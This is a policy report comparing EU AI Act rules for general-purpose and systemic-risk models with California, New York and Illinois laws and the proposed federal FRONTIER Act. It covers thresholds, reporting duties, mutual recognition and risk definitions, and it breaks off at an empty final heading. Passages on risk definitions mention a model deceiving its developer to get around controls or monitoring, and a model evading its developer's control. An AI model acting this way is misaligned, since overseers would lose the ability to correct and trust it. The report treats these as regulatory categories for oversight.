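# How U.S. policy could align with EU rules on standards, reporting and oversight of advanced AI developers

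## The EU's rules for advanced AI and the U.S. rules beside them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in all 27 member states. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Act bans a few practices, sets heavy requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and requires companies to tell users of some products that they are dealing with AI. A separate chapter covers the large models that many of those products run on. American companies build most of the leading models, so the heaviest duties in that chapter fall largely on them.

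The United States has no comprehensive national law of this kind. California has a law for developers of the most capable models, and New York and Illinois will have theirs at the start of 2027. A U.S. government that wanted to align more closely with the EU would be comparing a few state laws with one fairly detailed regulation.

### Which models the chapter covers

The Act's basic term is the general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of *Article 55*, such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition applies however a company releases the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

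A model in this sense is the trained network itself, and an AI system is what somebody builds around it, with an interface and a purpose. One company may make both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or a medical-software firm may pay to use a developer's model and build its own product on it. The Act uses "provider" for the company that puts the model on the market under its own name and "downstream provider" for the software firm that builds on it.

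No one can measure "significant generality" directly, so the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has issued guidelines with a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the count of calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above this threshold may still be too specialised to count, and a smaller one may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will enforce it on its own reading in the meantime.

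A smaller group of GPAI models forms a tier above the ordinary ones, called GPAI models with systemic risk. A systemic risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. The impact may come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's August 2026 notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), gives examples that include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control over a model, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation.

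A model enters this upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue with that notification that its model is an exception, but if the Commission rejects the arguments, the upper-tier duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

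### What providers have to do

Every provider of a GPAI model, whatever its tier, has four duties. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, lists them.

- **Technical documentation.** The provider keeps an up-to-date file on the model, covering among other things how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers, can ask for the file at any time. Until it asks, the file stays with the company.
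- **Information for customers.** Downstream providers must receive enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. Here the provider cannot wait for a request.
- **A copyright policy.** EU law lets rights holders reserve their works against automated text and data mining. The provider needs a policy for finding and respecting those reservations, and for complying with EU copyright law generally.
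- **A training-data summary.** The provider publishes a "sufficiently detailed" account of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they also publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission adds that the licence must be open, without monetisation, so a company that publishes its weights but charges for some uses may not qualify.

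Providers of upper-tier models have four further duties, even if they release the models as open source. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate EU-level systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and tampering.

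The duties for all providers mostly concern who gets to know what about a model. The upper-tier duties cover providers' conduct and come closest to what American states have begun to regulate.

### Why the Act binds companies in the United States

The Act applies to American developers that sell their models in Europe. Article 2 covers anyone who places a GPAI model on the EU market, whether they are established in the EU or in a third country (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act).

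A model supplied free of charge is still on the EU market if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission counts downloads, cloud services, integration into an app, and access through an API, which lets a customer's software call the model, as ways of supplying a model on the market. A Texas company that trains a model and opens its API to customers in Munich becomes a provider under the Act on the day the model first becomes available there.

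The EU's rules may also cover models that a company keeps in-house. In the Commission's reading, a company may place a model on the market by using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it offers to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. No court has yet tested this reading, which could matter a good deal for developers who run their strongest models internally first.

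Under the EU rules, a company that only adapts someone else's model usually does not count as a provider. It becomes one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and it then has to document only its changes.

A provider from outside the EU, such as an American developer, must appoint an authorised representative there by written mandate before placing a model on the EU market. The representative verifies that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled its other duties, keeps a copy of that documentation available for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. The authorities may contact the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaching its obligations, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models are exempt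 from appointing a representative unless the model is in the upper tier.

Much of the work these rules require concerns the model itself, such as evaluating it and securing its weights. A developer that sells the same model in the United States and the EU will do this work once for both markets. American companies that sell in Europe therefore already do some of what a U.S. law modelled on the Act would require. It is harder to say how much, because the Act's wording leaves so much open.

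### The Code of Practice

Article 55 says that evaluation must reflect "the state of the art", cybersecurity must be "adequate" and incidents must be reported "without undue delay". It does not specify which tests to run, what level of risk is too high or how many days developers have to report an incident. The Code of Practice provides those details.

Independent experts wrote the Code with input from companies, civil society and academics, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a Model Documentation Form for recording the required information, and the Copyright chapter offers practical ways to meet the duty on copyright policy. Both are for providers of all GPAI models. The Safety and Security chapter is by far the most demanding and is for the few companies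 with models in the upper tier. To meet the Act's requirement to assess and mitigate systemic risks, the chapter commits these companies to write a safety framework (an account of how they identify, assess and reduce severe risks) and to give the AI Office a report on each model. It also sets deadlines in days for reporting incidents.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act. It has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and argue to the Commission why those means are adequate. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller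 fines, and that the U.S. administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since several large firms declined the Code in whole or in part, but the incentives all favor signing.

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that the first list of signatories had about 26 companies. The Commission's list as of September 2026 has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe, and Cohere from Canada. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code and is still not on the list. It is still bound by the Act and must show how it complies.

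xAI accepted the safety chapter, which has the most onerous engineering commitments, but declined the chapters on documentation and copyright. At least for xAI, the risk-management part of the European model was easier to accept than the rest. One company's choice is weak evidence about the industry, but nearly every large American developer has now committed to the safety chapter.

Following the Code does not give a company the presumption of legal compliance that it would get from following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the EU has formally cited for this purpose. Providers may also rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. In practice a signatory is fairly safe, because the Commission, which would bring any case, has judged the Code adequate. But the Court of Justice could still read the Act more strictly than the Code does.

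The Code is formally open to influence from abroad. Article 56 instructs the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages the drawing up of codes, and to support their revision as standards emerge. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, works on applying the Code consistently, and most of the large American developers are entitled to join.

### The timetable, and what changed in 2026

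The duties arrived in stages.

| Date | What it means for providers of GPAI models |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties apply to models newly placed on the EU market |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including through fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The year between the second and third dates was effectively a grace period, because the duties were binding but the AI Office could not yet punish breaches. The Office offered to work closely with signatories of the Code in particular, and promised to treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

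That period is over. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. As of December 2026, there are only about four months of enforcement to learn from, so claims that the European rules have succeeded or failed are mostly extrapolations from their text.

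Six days before the enforcement date, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) puts the law's entry into force at 27 July 2026 and lists "delayed enforcement of key obligations" among its main changes. The delay applies to the rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to apply the rules.

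The European Commission confirmed on 3 August 2026 that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules for providers of GPAI models, including those with systemic risk, the day before. The Omnibus did not postpone this enforcement, so American commentary that says the EU "paused" its AI law is wrong about the rules for frontier models.

The Omnibus changed the standing of codes of practice. Previously, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code general validity throughout the Union. Parliament and the Council removed that power, reasoning that codes "have limited legal effect" and did not need such formal approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publishes the result. Providers can still rely on a code that passes. The Code will therefore remain voluntary, and a U.S. statute that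 made its commitments binding would go further than the EU has gone with the Code.

A second change made the AI Office the sole supervisor of products built by the same company as the underlying model, with exceptions that include AI in regulated goods. OpenAI, for instance, deals with the AI Office over both its models and ChatGPT, instead of dealing with national regulators over the chatbot.

The Commission's announcements also refer to a separate code, with more than 180 signatories, on labelling AI-generated content. That code does not cover how developers test their models or manage systemic risk.

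### The American rules

The federal government once required reports from developers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies training the most powerful models report their training plans, who held the models' weights, how the companies protected those weights, and the results of adversarial tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports regular, but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

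Like the upper tier of the AI Act, the order covered testing and security. But it mainly required companies to report to the government, and it did not make them reduce the risks they found. A president can create a reporting duty quickly by executive order, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly, and this order lasted less than fifteen months.

Three states have since passed laws to fill the gap. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's SB 315 at the start of the same year, according to The Paypers, a trade publication, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). All three regulate frontier developers, the usual American term for companies that train models above a compute threshold. That threshold is generally higher than the EU's. SB 53 and the RAISE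 Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and the Illinois law is broadly similar.

California's is the only one of the three state laws now in force. A developer based in San Francisco with customers in Paris already answers to California's authorities for its published framework and to the AI Office for its compliance with the AI Act. Within a month, it may also have to answer to New York and Illinois.

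These state laws do not bind the federal government, and there is no comprehensive federal AI statute. Members of Congress have introduced competing bills. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models.

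## Four ways to align, from shared tests to accepting each other's filings

Alignment here means any U.S. measure that lets a developer use more of the same work to meet both American and European requirements, or that gives American officials information their European counterparts already receive. The United States could align without copying any of the AI Act, or it could go further than copying and accept a developer's EU filing in place of a U.S. one. The four forms of alignment differ considerably in how much they cost developers and how tightly they tie American rules to European ones.

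### The four forms

The loosest form of alignment is to share technical methods while the laws stay different. Suppose American and European experts agree on how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, including which tasks to set, how hard to try to get past the model's safeguards, and how to report the score. A developer could then run the test once and use the results in both the U.S. and the EU. Each government would still decide when to require the test and what result is unacceptable. The U.S. government would gain some influence over what the AI Office accepts as "state of the art". It would give up almost no control, since it could drop a shared method at any time, but it would gain no right to see anyone's results.

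Under duplicate filing, a developer must send the U.S. government whatever it reports to the EU. This adds little work for the developer, which has already written the documents, though it gives a second set of officials access to trade secrets. The U.S. government learns what the EU learns and has to write very few rules, but the EU decides what American officials see. If the EU cut back its reporting duties, the U.S. government would receive less too, and the EU has shown with the Omnibus of July 2026 that it does amend the Act. A developer that kept a model out of Europe would have no EU reports on that model to send.

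With matching duties, Congress or a state enacts its own obligations that resemble the EU's. The developer then answers to two enforcers but can satisfy both with much of the same work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates this overlap. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote the template for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the safety chapter of the Code of Practice and secondarily on sources that include California's SB 53. One framework can plausibly serve both regimes, although the template doesn't show that both regulators would accept it. The U.S. government gains duties it can enforce itself, including against developers that don't sell in Europe. It also keeps control of the text, but the two sets of rules will diverge if the EU changes its own and Congress doesn't follow.

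Some matching may already be under way in the states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together move American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. But its comparison relies on the Act's rules for high-risk products, and it concedes that general-purpose AI does not fit a product-based approach. The resemblance therefore has to be checked duty by duty for frontier models.

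Recognition means that compliance with one jurisdiction's rule counts as compliance with another's. It can spare developers the most work, because they may no longer need to do an entire test or filing, and the government doesn't need staff to review that filing. But the government has to trust someone else's work. How much control it gives up depends on what it recognises.

*The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, an OECD working paper by Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), distinguishes between recognising another country's rules and recognising its testing. When countries recognise each other's rules, a product that is legal to sell in one is legal to sell in the other. The paper found only two examples, one inside the EU and one between Australia and New Zealand, and both rest on unusually deep economic ties. When countries recognise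 each other's testing, each keeps its own rules but accepts that certain bodies in the other country are competent to check products against those rules. The paper counted more than 130 of these more modest agreements.

Recognition also matters only where there is a reporting duty that an EU filing can satisfy. The U.S. has no comprehensive federal reporting duty for frontier models, so very little would change if Congress declared that EU filings satisfy federal reporting law. Federal recognition would have to come with matching duties or after them.

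### RAND's list of options from 2024

*General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to list the American options. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, published it a week after the AI Act entered into force. The options fall into three groups: cooperating on evaluation standards, harmonising reporting requirements, and tracking how companies manage risks and incidents.

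RAND groups the options by subject, so one group can contain more than one form of alignment. On incidents, for example, the report mentions both copying the EU's requirements, which would be a matching duty, and having companies forward their EU reports, which would be duplicate filing. The report does not include recognition as an option.

In their report, Smith and colleagues wrote that they refrained from "definitive recommendations", and they acknowledged that policymakers might prefer a more hands-off approach than the EU's. They also doubted that the United States should adopt the GPAI rules wholesale, because many details were still unknown.

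Several of the options relied on Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Smith and colleagues suggested that the government could keep the order's reporting requirement for models above 10^26 FLOP, and they described duplicate filing as a way to get more information than the order already provided. They hoped that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, would use its work under the order to develop benchmarks with the AI Office. They also cited a planned dialogue between the AI Office and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Without the order, duplicate filing would have to create a federal reporting system, whereas RAND had expected it to supplement an existing one.

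RAND's expectation that the large American developers would stay in the European market and comply with the Act regardless of U.S. policy has held up better, and nearly all of them have now signed at least the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. The Code also supplies many of the details that were missing in 2024, which removes one of RAND's reasons for caution about copying the EU rules.

### California's recognition clause

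California's SB 53 already has a recognition clause, though it covers only incident reporting. Developers normally report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The clause lets that office designate, by regulation, a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state's reporting rules.

The federal document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California, which is willing to go without the reports if the document meets these conditions.

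A developer that wants to use this route must declare its intent to the Office of Emergency Services. It then complies with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal requirements, and violates California law if it fails to meet them. This applies even to voluntary federal guidance, which would not normally be binding on its own, so a developer that opted in and then missed a deadline in the guidance would violate the state statute. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation, which it must do if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

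California gives up little control here because it judges equivalence itself, one document at a time, and can change its mind. Australia and New Zealand, by contrast, presume that each other's rules for goods are adequate unless they have listed an exception.

Only federal documents can qualify under the clause, so an EU incident report could count in California only if Congress or a federal agency required developers to forward their EU reports and the California office designated that requirement. The office might well refuse, because EU reports may omit some incidents that California requires developers to report. *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the EU defines a "serious incident" much more broadly than California defines a "critical safety incident", and includes environmental damage and infringements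 of fundamental rights. But California's definition also covers a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed. A developer might not have to report that to the EU.

### What happened to earlier transatlantic agreements

The United States and the EU already tried recognition in 1998, when they concluded a mutual recognition agreement on product testing in six sectors after four years of negotiation. Neither side changed its rules. The agreement was meant to prevent duplicate testing by letting approved American bodies test products against European requirements before export, and European bodies do the same for the American market.

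Correia de Brito and colleagues traced what happened to the agreement. The annexes on telecoms equipment and on electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb one another) took effect in December 2000 and still worked when they wrote. Telecoms was an easy case because it was becoming a global market that relied increasingly on international standards. The annex on recreational boats covered safety. It ran from 2000 to 2006 and stopped working after the EU added requirements on emissions and noise.

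The electrical-safety annex never got started. The EU let manufacturers of low-voltage goods declare their own compliance, while the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to assess the European laboratories. OSHA complained that the EU had passed on applications from 15 countries, many not in English, without much review. It insisted on visiting the laboratories, although the annex left site visits to European authorities, and in October 2000 it began charging for the work. The European Commission thought this violated the agreement. The medical-devices annex also failed after five years, because the two sides disagreed about how much risk to patients was acceptable and how much to pay to reduce it.

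By 2003 the working annexes covered only about a fifth of the trade in the main sectors. The Commission concluded in 2004 that it should sign no more agreements of this type with the United States, and that recognition was most likely to succeed where the underlying rules were already aligned. For example, an agreement on marine equipment from the same year was relatively easy to conclude because both sides already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organisation.

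Medicines are the most instructive case because recognition failed at first and later succeeded. The 1998 annex was meant to let the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. The FDA would not treat the European inspectorates as equivalent without checking them country by country, and one of its officials said the agency would not compromise its health mission for the trade balance. According to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement I Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023), the two sides never fully implemented the annex.

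Reviving it took regulators years of work. In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to share certain trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that could show they would protect them. From 2014 FDA staff went to Europe to watch the EU audit its own inspectorates. They then reviewed each authority's conflict-of-interest policies, inspection reports and training records. An amended annex took effect in November 2017, and the FDA finished checking the authorities for human medicines in July 2019, more than twenty years after the original agreement. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reported that the FDA had by then deferred 157 inspections in the EU. This saved the FDA work, but Abdoo, an FDA official, wrote that the agency needed better data on the results.

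The FDA kept more control than the word "recognition" implies. It relies on the Europeans' findings but draws its own conclusions from them, so it need not take the same enforcement action. It can also still inspect any factory at any time.

In the cases that worked, recognition followed common international standards for telecoms and ships, and a long period of regulators checking each other's work for medicines. Frontier AI has neither yet. Methods for evaluating models are unsettled, and the AI Office has been enforcing the GPAI rules for only four months. But there are only a few large developers, so American and European officials would have far fewer companies to compare notes on than the FDA has factories to oversee.

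### Whether the AI Act leaves room for recognition

The AI Act provides for recognition, but not where frontier developers need it. *Article 39* allows testing bodies from outside the EU to do the work of "notified bodies", the outside organisations that certify some products for the European market. The EU must have an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. Under *Recital 127*, the European Commission should actively pursue such agreements.

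But Article 39 belongs to the chapter on high-risk AI systems. Notified bodies do not certify GPAI models, so an American body would have no certificate to issue. Article 55, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also does not list compliance with a foreign law among the ways to show that an upper-tier model meets the Act.

A developer that does not follow the Code could still submit the documents it wrote for California as evidence of "alternative adequate means". This would save some drafting but would not amount to recognition, because the Commission would judge the documents against the EU's duties.

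International standards are a more promising route. According to the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and other independent experts drafted, signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" that cover its provisions. If American and European bodies adopted the same international standard, such as one for evaluating models, a developer could use it in both places. That would resemble the marine-equipment agreement, where the common rules came first.

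Article 78 of the Act also permits the kind of information sharing that made the medicines agreement possible. The Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements with it. American officials could in principle get some documents from the AI Office this way without a duplicate-filing law, but they would depend on the Commission's willingness to share them, a dependence that such a law would avoid.

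Congress could decide by itself to accept EU filings, but the EU could not accept American filings in place of its own without changing its law or concluding an agreement. For now, a U.S. offer of recognition would therefore make compliance easier for developers without securing anything from the EU in return.

### One model release under each form

A hypothetical developer in San Francisco has signed the Code of Practice and is about to release its first model large enough to fall in the EU's upper tier and trigger all of SB 53's requirements. It notifies the Commission on 2 November 2026 and plans to release the model in the EU and the U.S. on 15 December.

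The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the developer to confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The earlier deadline in this case is 30 November. The developer then has five business days, until 7 December, to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the developer must also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before the model goes on the market.

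In California, the developer publishes its framework. Before releasing a model, it also publishes a transparency report. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says this report covers intended uses, restrictions and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. The developer sends the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its risk assessments for internal use of its models. It may give the federal government early access to the model under the voluntary arrangement of June 2026, but it has no regular federal report to file.

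The table compares this with the four forms of alignment, assuming Congress directs any federal filings to CAISI and leaves California's law in place.

| Arrangement | What the AI Office receives | What U.S. authorities receive |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Notification, unredacted framework, model report, any serious-incident reports | California: confidential risk summaries and any critical-safety-incident reports, besides the published framework and transparency report |
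| Shared methods | The same documents, with results from jointly agreed tests | The same California documents, drawing on the same test results |
| Duplicate filing | No change | California's documents, plus copies to CAISI of everything sent to the AI Office |
| Matching duties | No change | California's documents, plus a framework, model report and incident reports that a federal statute requires CAISI to receive |
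| Recognition of EU filings | No change | California's documents, plus a declaration to CAISI that the developer relies on its EU filings |

In this example, CAISI would receive much the same documents under duplicate filing as under matching duties. But if the developer decided to stay out of the EU market, CAISI would receive them only under matching duties. Under recognition, CAISI might hold no documents and would have to trust that the AI Office had read them properly, unless Congress made copies a condition of recognition, much as the FDA insists on seeing inspection reports.

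None of the four approaches would remove a document from the developer's current list. Recognition would spare it only a federal report that does not exist yet. Existing law could remove only one of its current filings, California's incident report, and only if the federal government adopted a reporting rule, California's Office of Emergency Services designated that rule, and the developer declared that it would follow the rule.

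## Which models and which risks the rules would cover

The San Francisco developer in that example had crossed the thresholds in both Europe and California. Other developers may cross only one, in which case even identical duties have different effects. If Congress copied the EU's duty to assess systemic risks word for word but applied it only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a company with a model trained at 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have to assess those risks to sell it in Munich but not in Chicago.

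The duties have already become fairly similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four measures in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing a model's risks and reducing those risks. The nine differ much more on which companies they cover and which risks those companies must consider. CSIS concluded that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current U.S. state law.

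### Compute, revenue and spending

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, defines a threshold as a simple rule that brings more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity, such as training compute. Legislators worry about dangerous capabilities, but these are hard to measure, so they use compute, which is easier to count and has tended to rise with capability.

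The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies regardless of the company's size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can do this on its own initiative if it learns of a risky model that the provider hasn't reported to it. For models that power AI agents, the Commission's preliminary view is that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A provider can ask for a designation to be reassessed, but only after six months and with new evidence.

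Most American texts start from the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, 10^26 operations, and add a test of company size. California's SB 53 bases this test on revenue in the previous calendar year, and according to CSIS the final version of New York's RAISE Act does the same. In California, the revenue test applies only to the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. A developer with less revenue but a model above 10^26 still has to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.

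The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create three tiers. The bill has been before House committees since 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

| Tier | Training compute | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GPAI model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | No test |
| California: large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
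| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No test |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |

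Under the bill, every frontier developer would have to produce transparency and incident reports. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit, and very large ones would need an assessment by an independent verification organization as well. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, says it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The tiers put the expensive duties on companies that can afford them, and the government would have only a few companies to supervise closely. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a model can be just as dangerous when its developer has no customers yet.

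The bill may also be stricter than the EU with companies that adapt someone else's model, because it adds the compute of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. On a literal reading, a company that lightly adapted another developer's 10^26 model might become a frontier developer, whereas under the EU's one-third rule it would normally not count as a provider.

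### How many models fall between the thresholds

Using data from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as of May 2026, and three above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The EU would presume that all of them pose systemic risk, while the American compute threshold would cover only the three above 10^26.

No newer count appears to be public, and the one from May is almost certainly too low. The three models it lists above 10^26 all came out in 2025, and none is from Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, paired the 10^26 threshold with a training cost of $100 million. At that cost, Anthropic's spending in that quarter would pay for about a hundred such runs. Much of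 the money goes to serving customers, but it would be very surprising if the company had trained nothing above 10^26.

The count is low mainly because developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. An older Epoch AI list, from about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25. Epoch labelled only nine of those estimates "high-precision" and gave no figure for eight of the models. It named 22 more that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

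When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. For models whose compute Epoch knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which could move a model across a threshold. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but CSIS counts it above 10^26. The list also gives a "speculative" estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, which is not among the three models CSIS counts above 10^26. Regulators can ask developers for the real numbers, but they too depend on what the companies report, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

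Both thresholds will probably cover many more models in a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

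Epoch's central projection assumes that the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, but the pattern has broken at least once. Earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 did not continue that trend, which would have required 10^27 FLOP of initial training.

Compute is also becoming a weaker guide to capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using far more compute when the model runs, so that it works longer on each problem. Neither the EU's threshold nor the FRONTIER Act's counts the compute that customers use when they run the finished model.

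### Which risks count

Every state bill that CSIS examined covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. SB 53 added loss of control over the model, as did the later New York and Illinois laws. A risk is catastrophic under these laws only if it could cause more than about 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

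The definition before the U.S. House of Representatives is similar. The FRONTIER Act covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. During that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
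- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

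The words "single incident" narrow the definition considerably. If a model ran 100,000 separate frauds that cost victims $2 billion in total, a developer could argue that no single incident came near the threshold. A cyberattack that closed a group of hospitals and killed twelve patients would also fall short unless it seriously injured many more people or caused enormous property damage.

The EU's definition of systemic risk has no casualty threshold. Most of the European Commission's examples appear in the American texts in some form, but harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights do not. For example, a model could run a persuasion campaign with thousands of invented voters, each adapting its arguments to the person it was talking to. A developer in the EU's upper tier would have to assess and mitigate that risk, but it would fall outside the American definitions because the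 campaign would cause no deaths or property loss.

A risk assessment written for the EU would contain most of the evidence an American regulator would want, while one limited to American catastrophic risks would miss some of the risks that EU rules cover. Even for risks covered by both sets of rules, the developer would have to draw separate conclusions from its tests. A test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network might be enough to show a systemic risk under EU rules, but the FRONTIER Act would also require the developer to judge how many people might die in one attack.

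The EU's approach can cover harm spread thinly over millions of people, but it leaves developers less certain about when they have considered enough risks. The American figures look more precise, but developers would have to estimate the harm in advance, and nobody can reliably tell whether releasing a model creates a material risk of 40 deaths or of 60.

### Three developers

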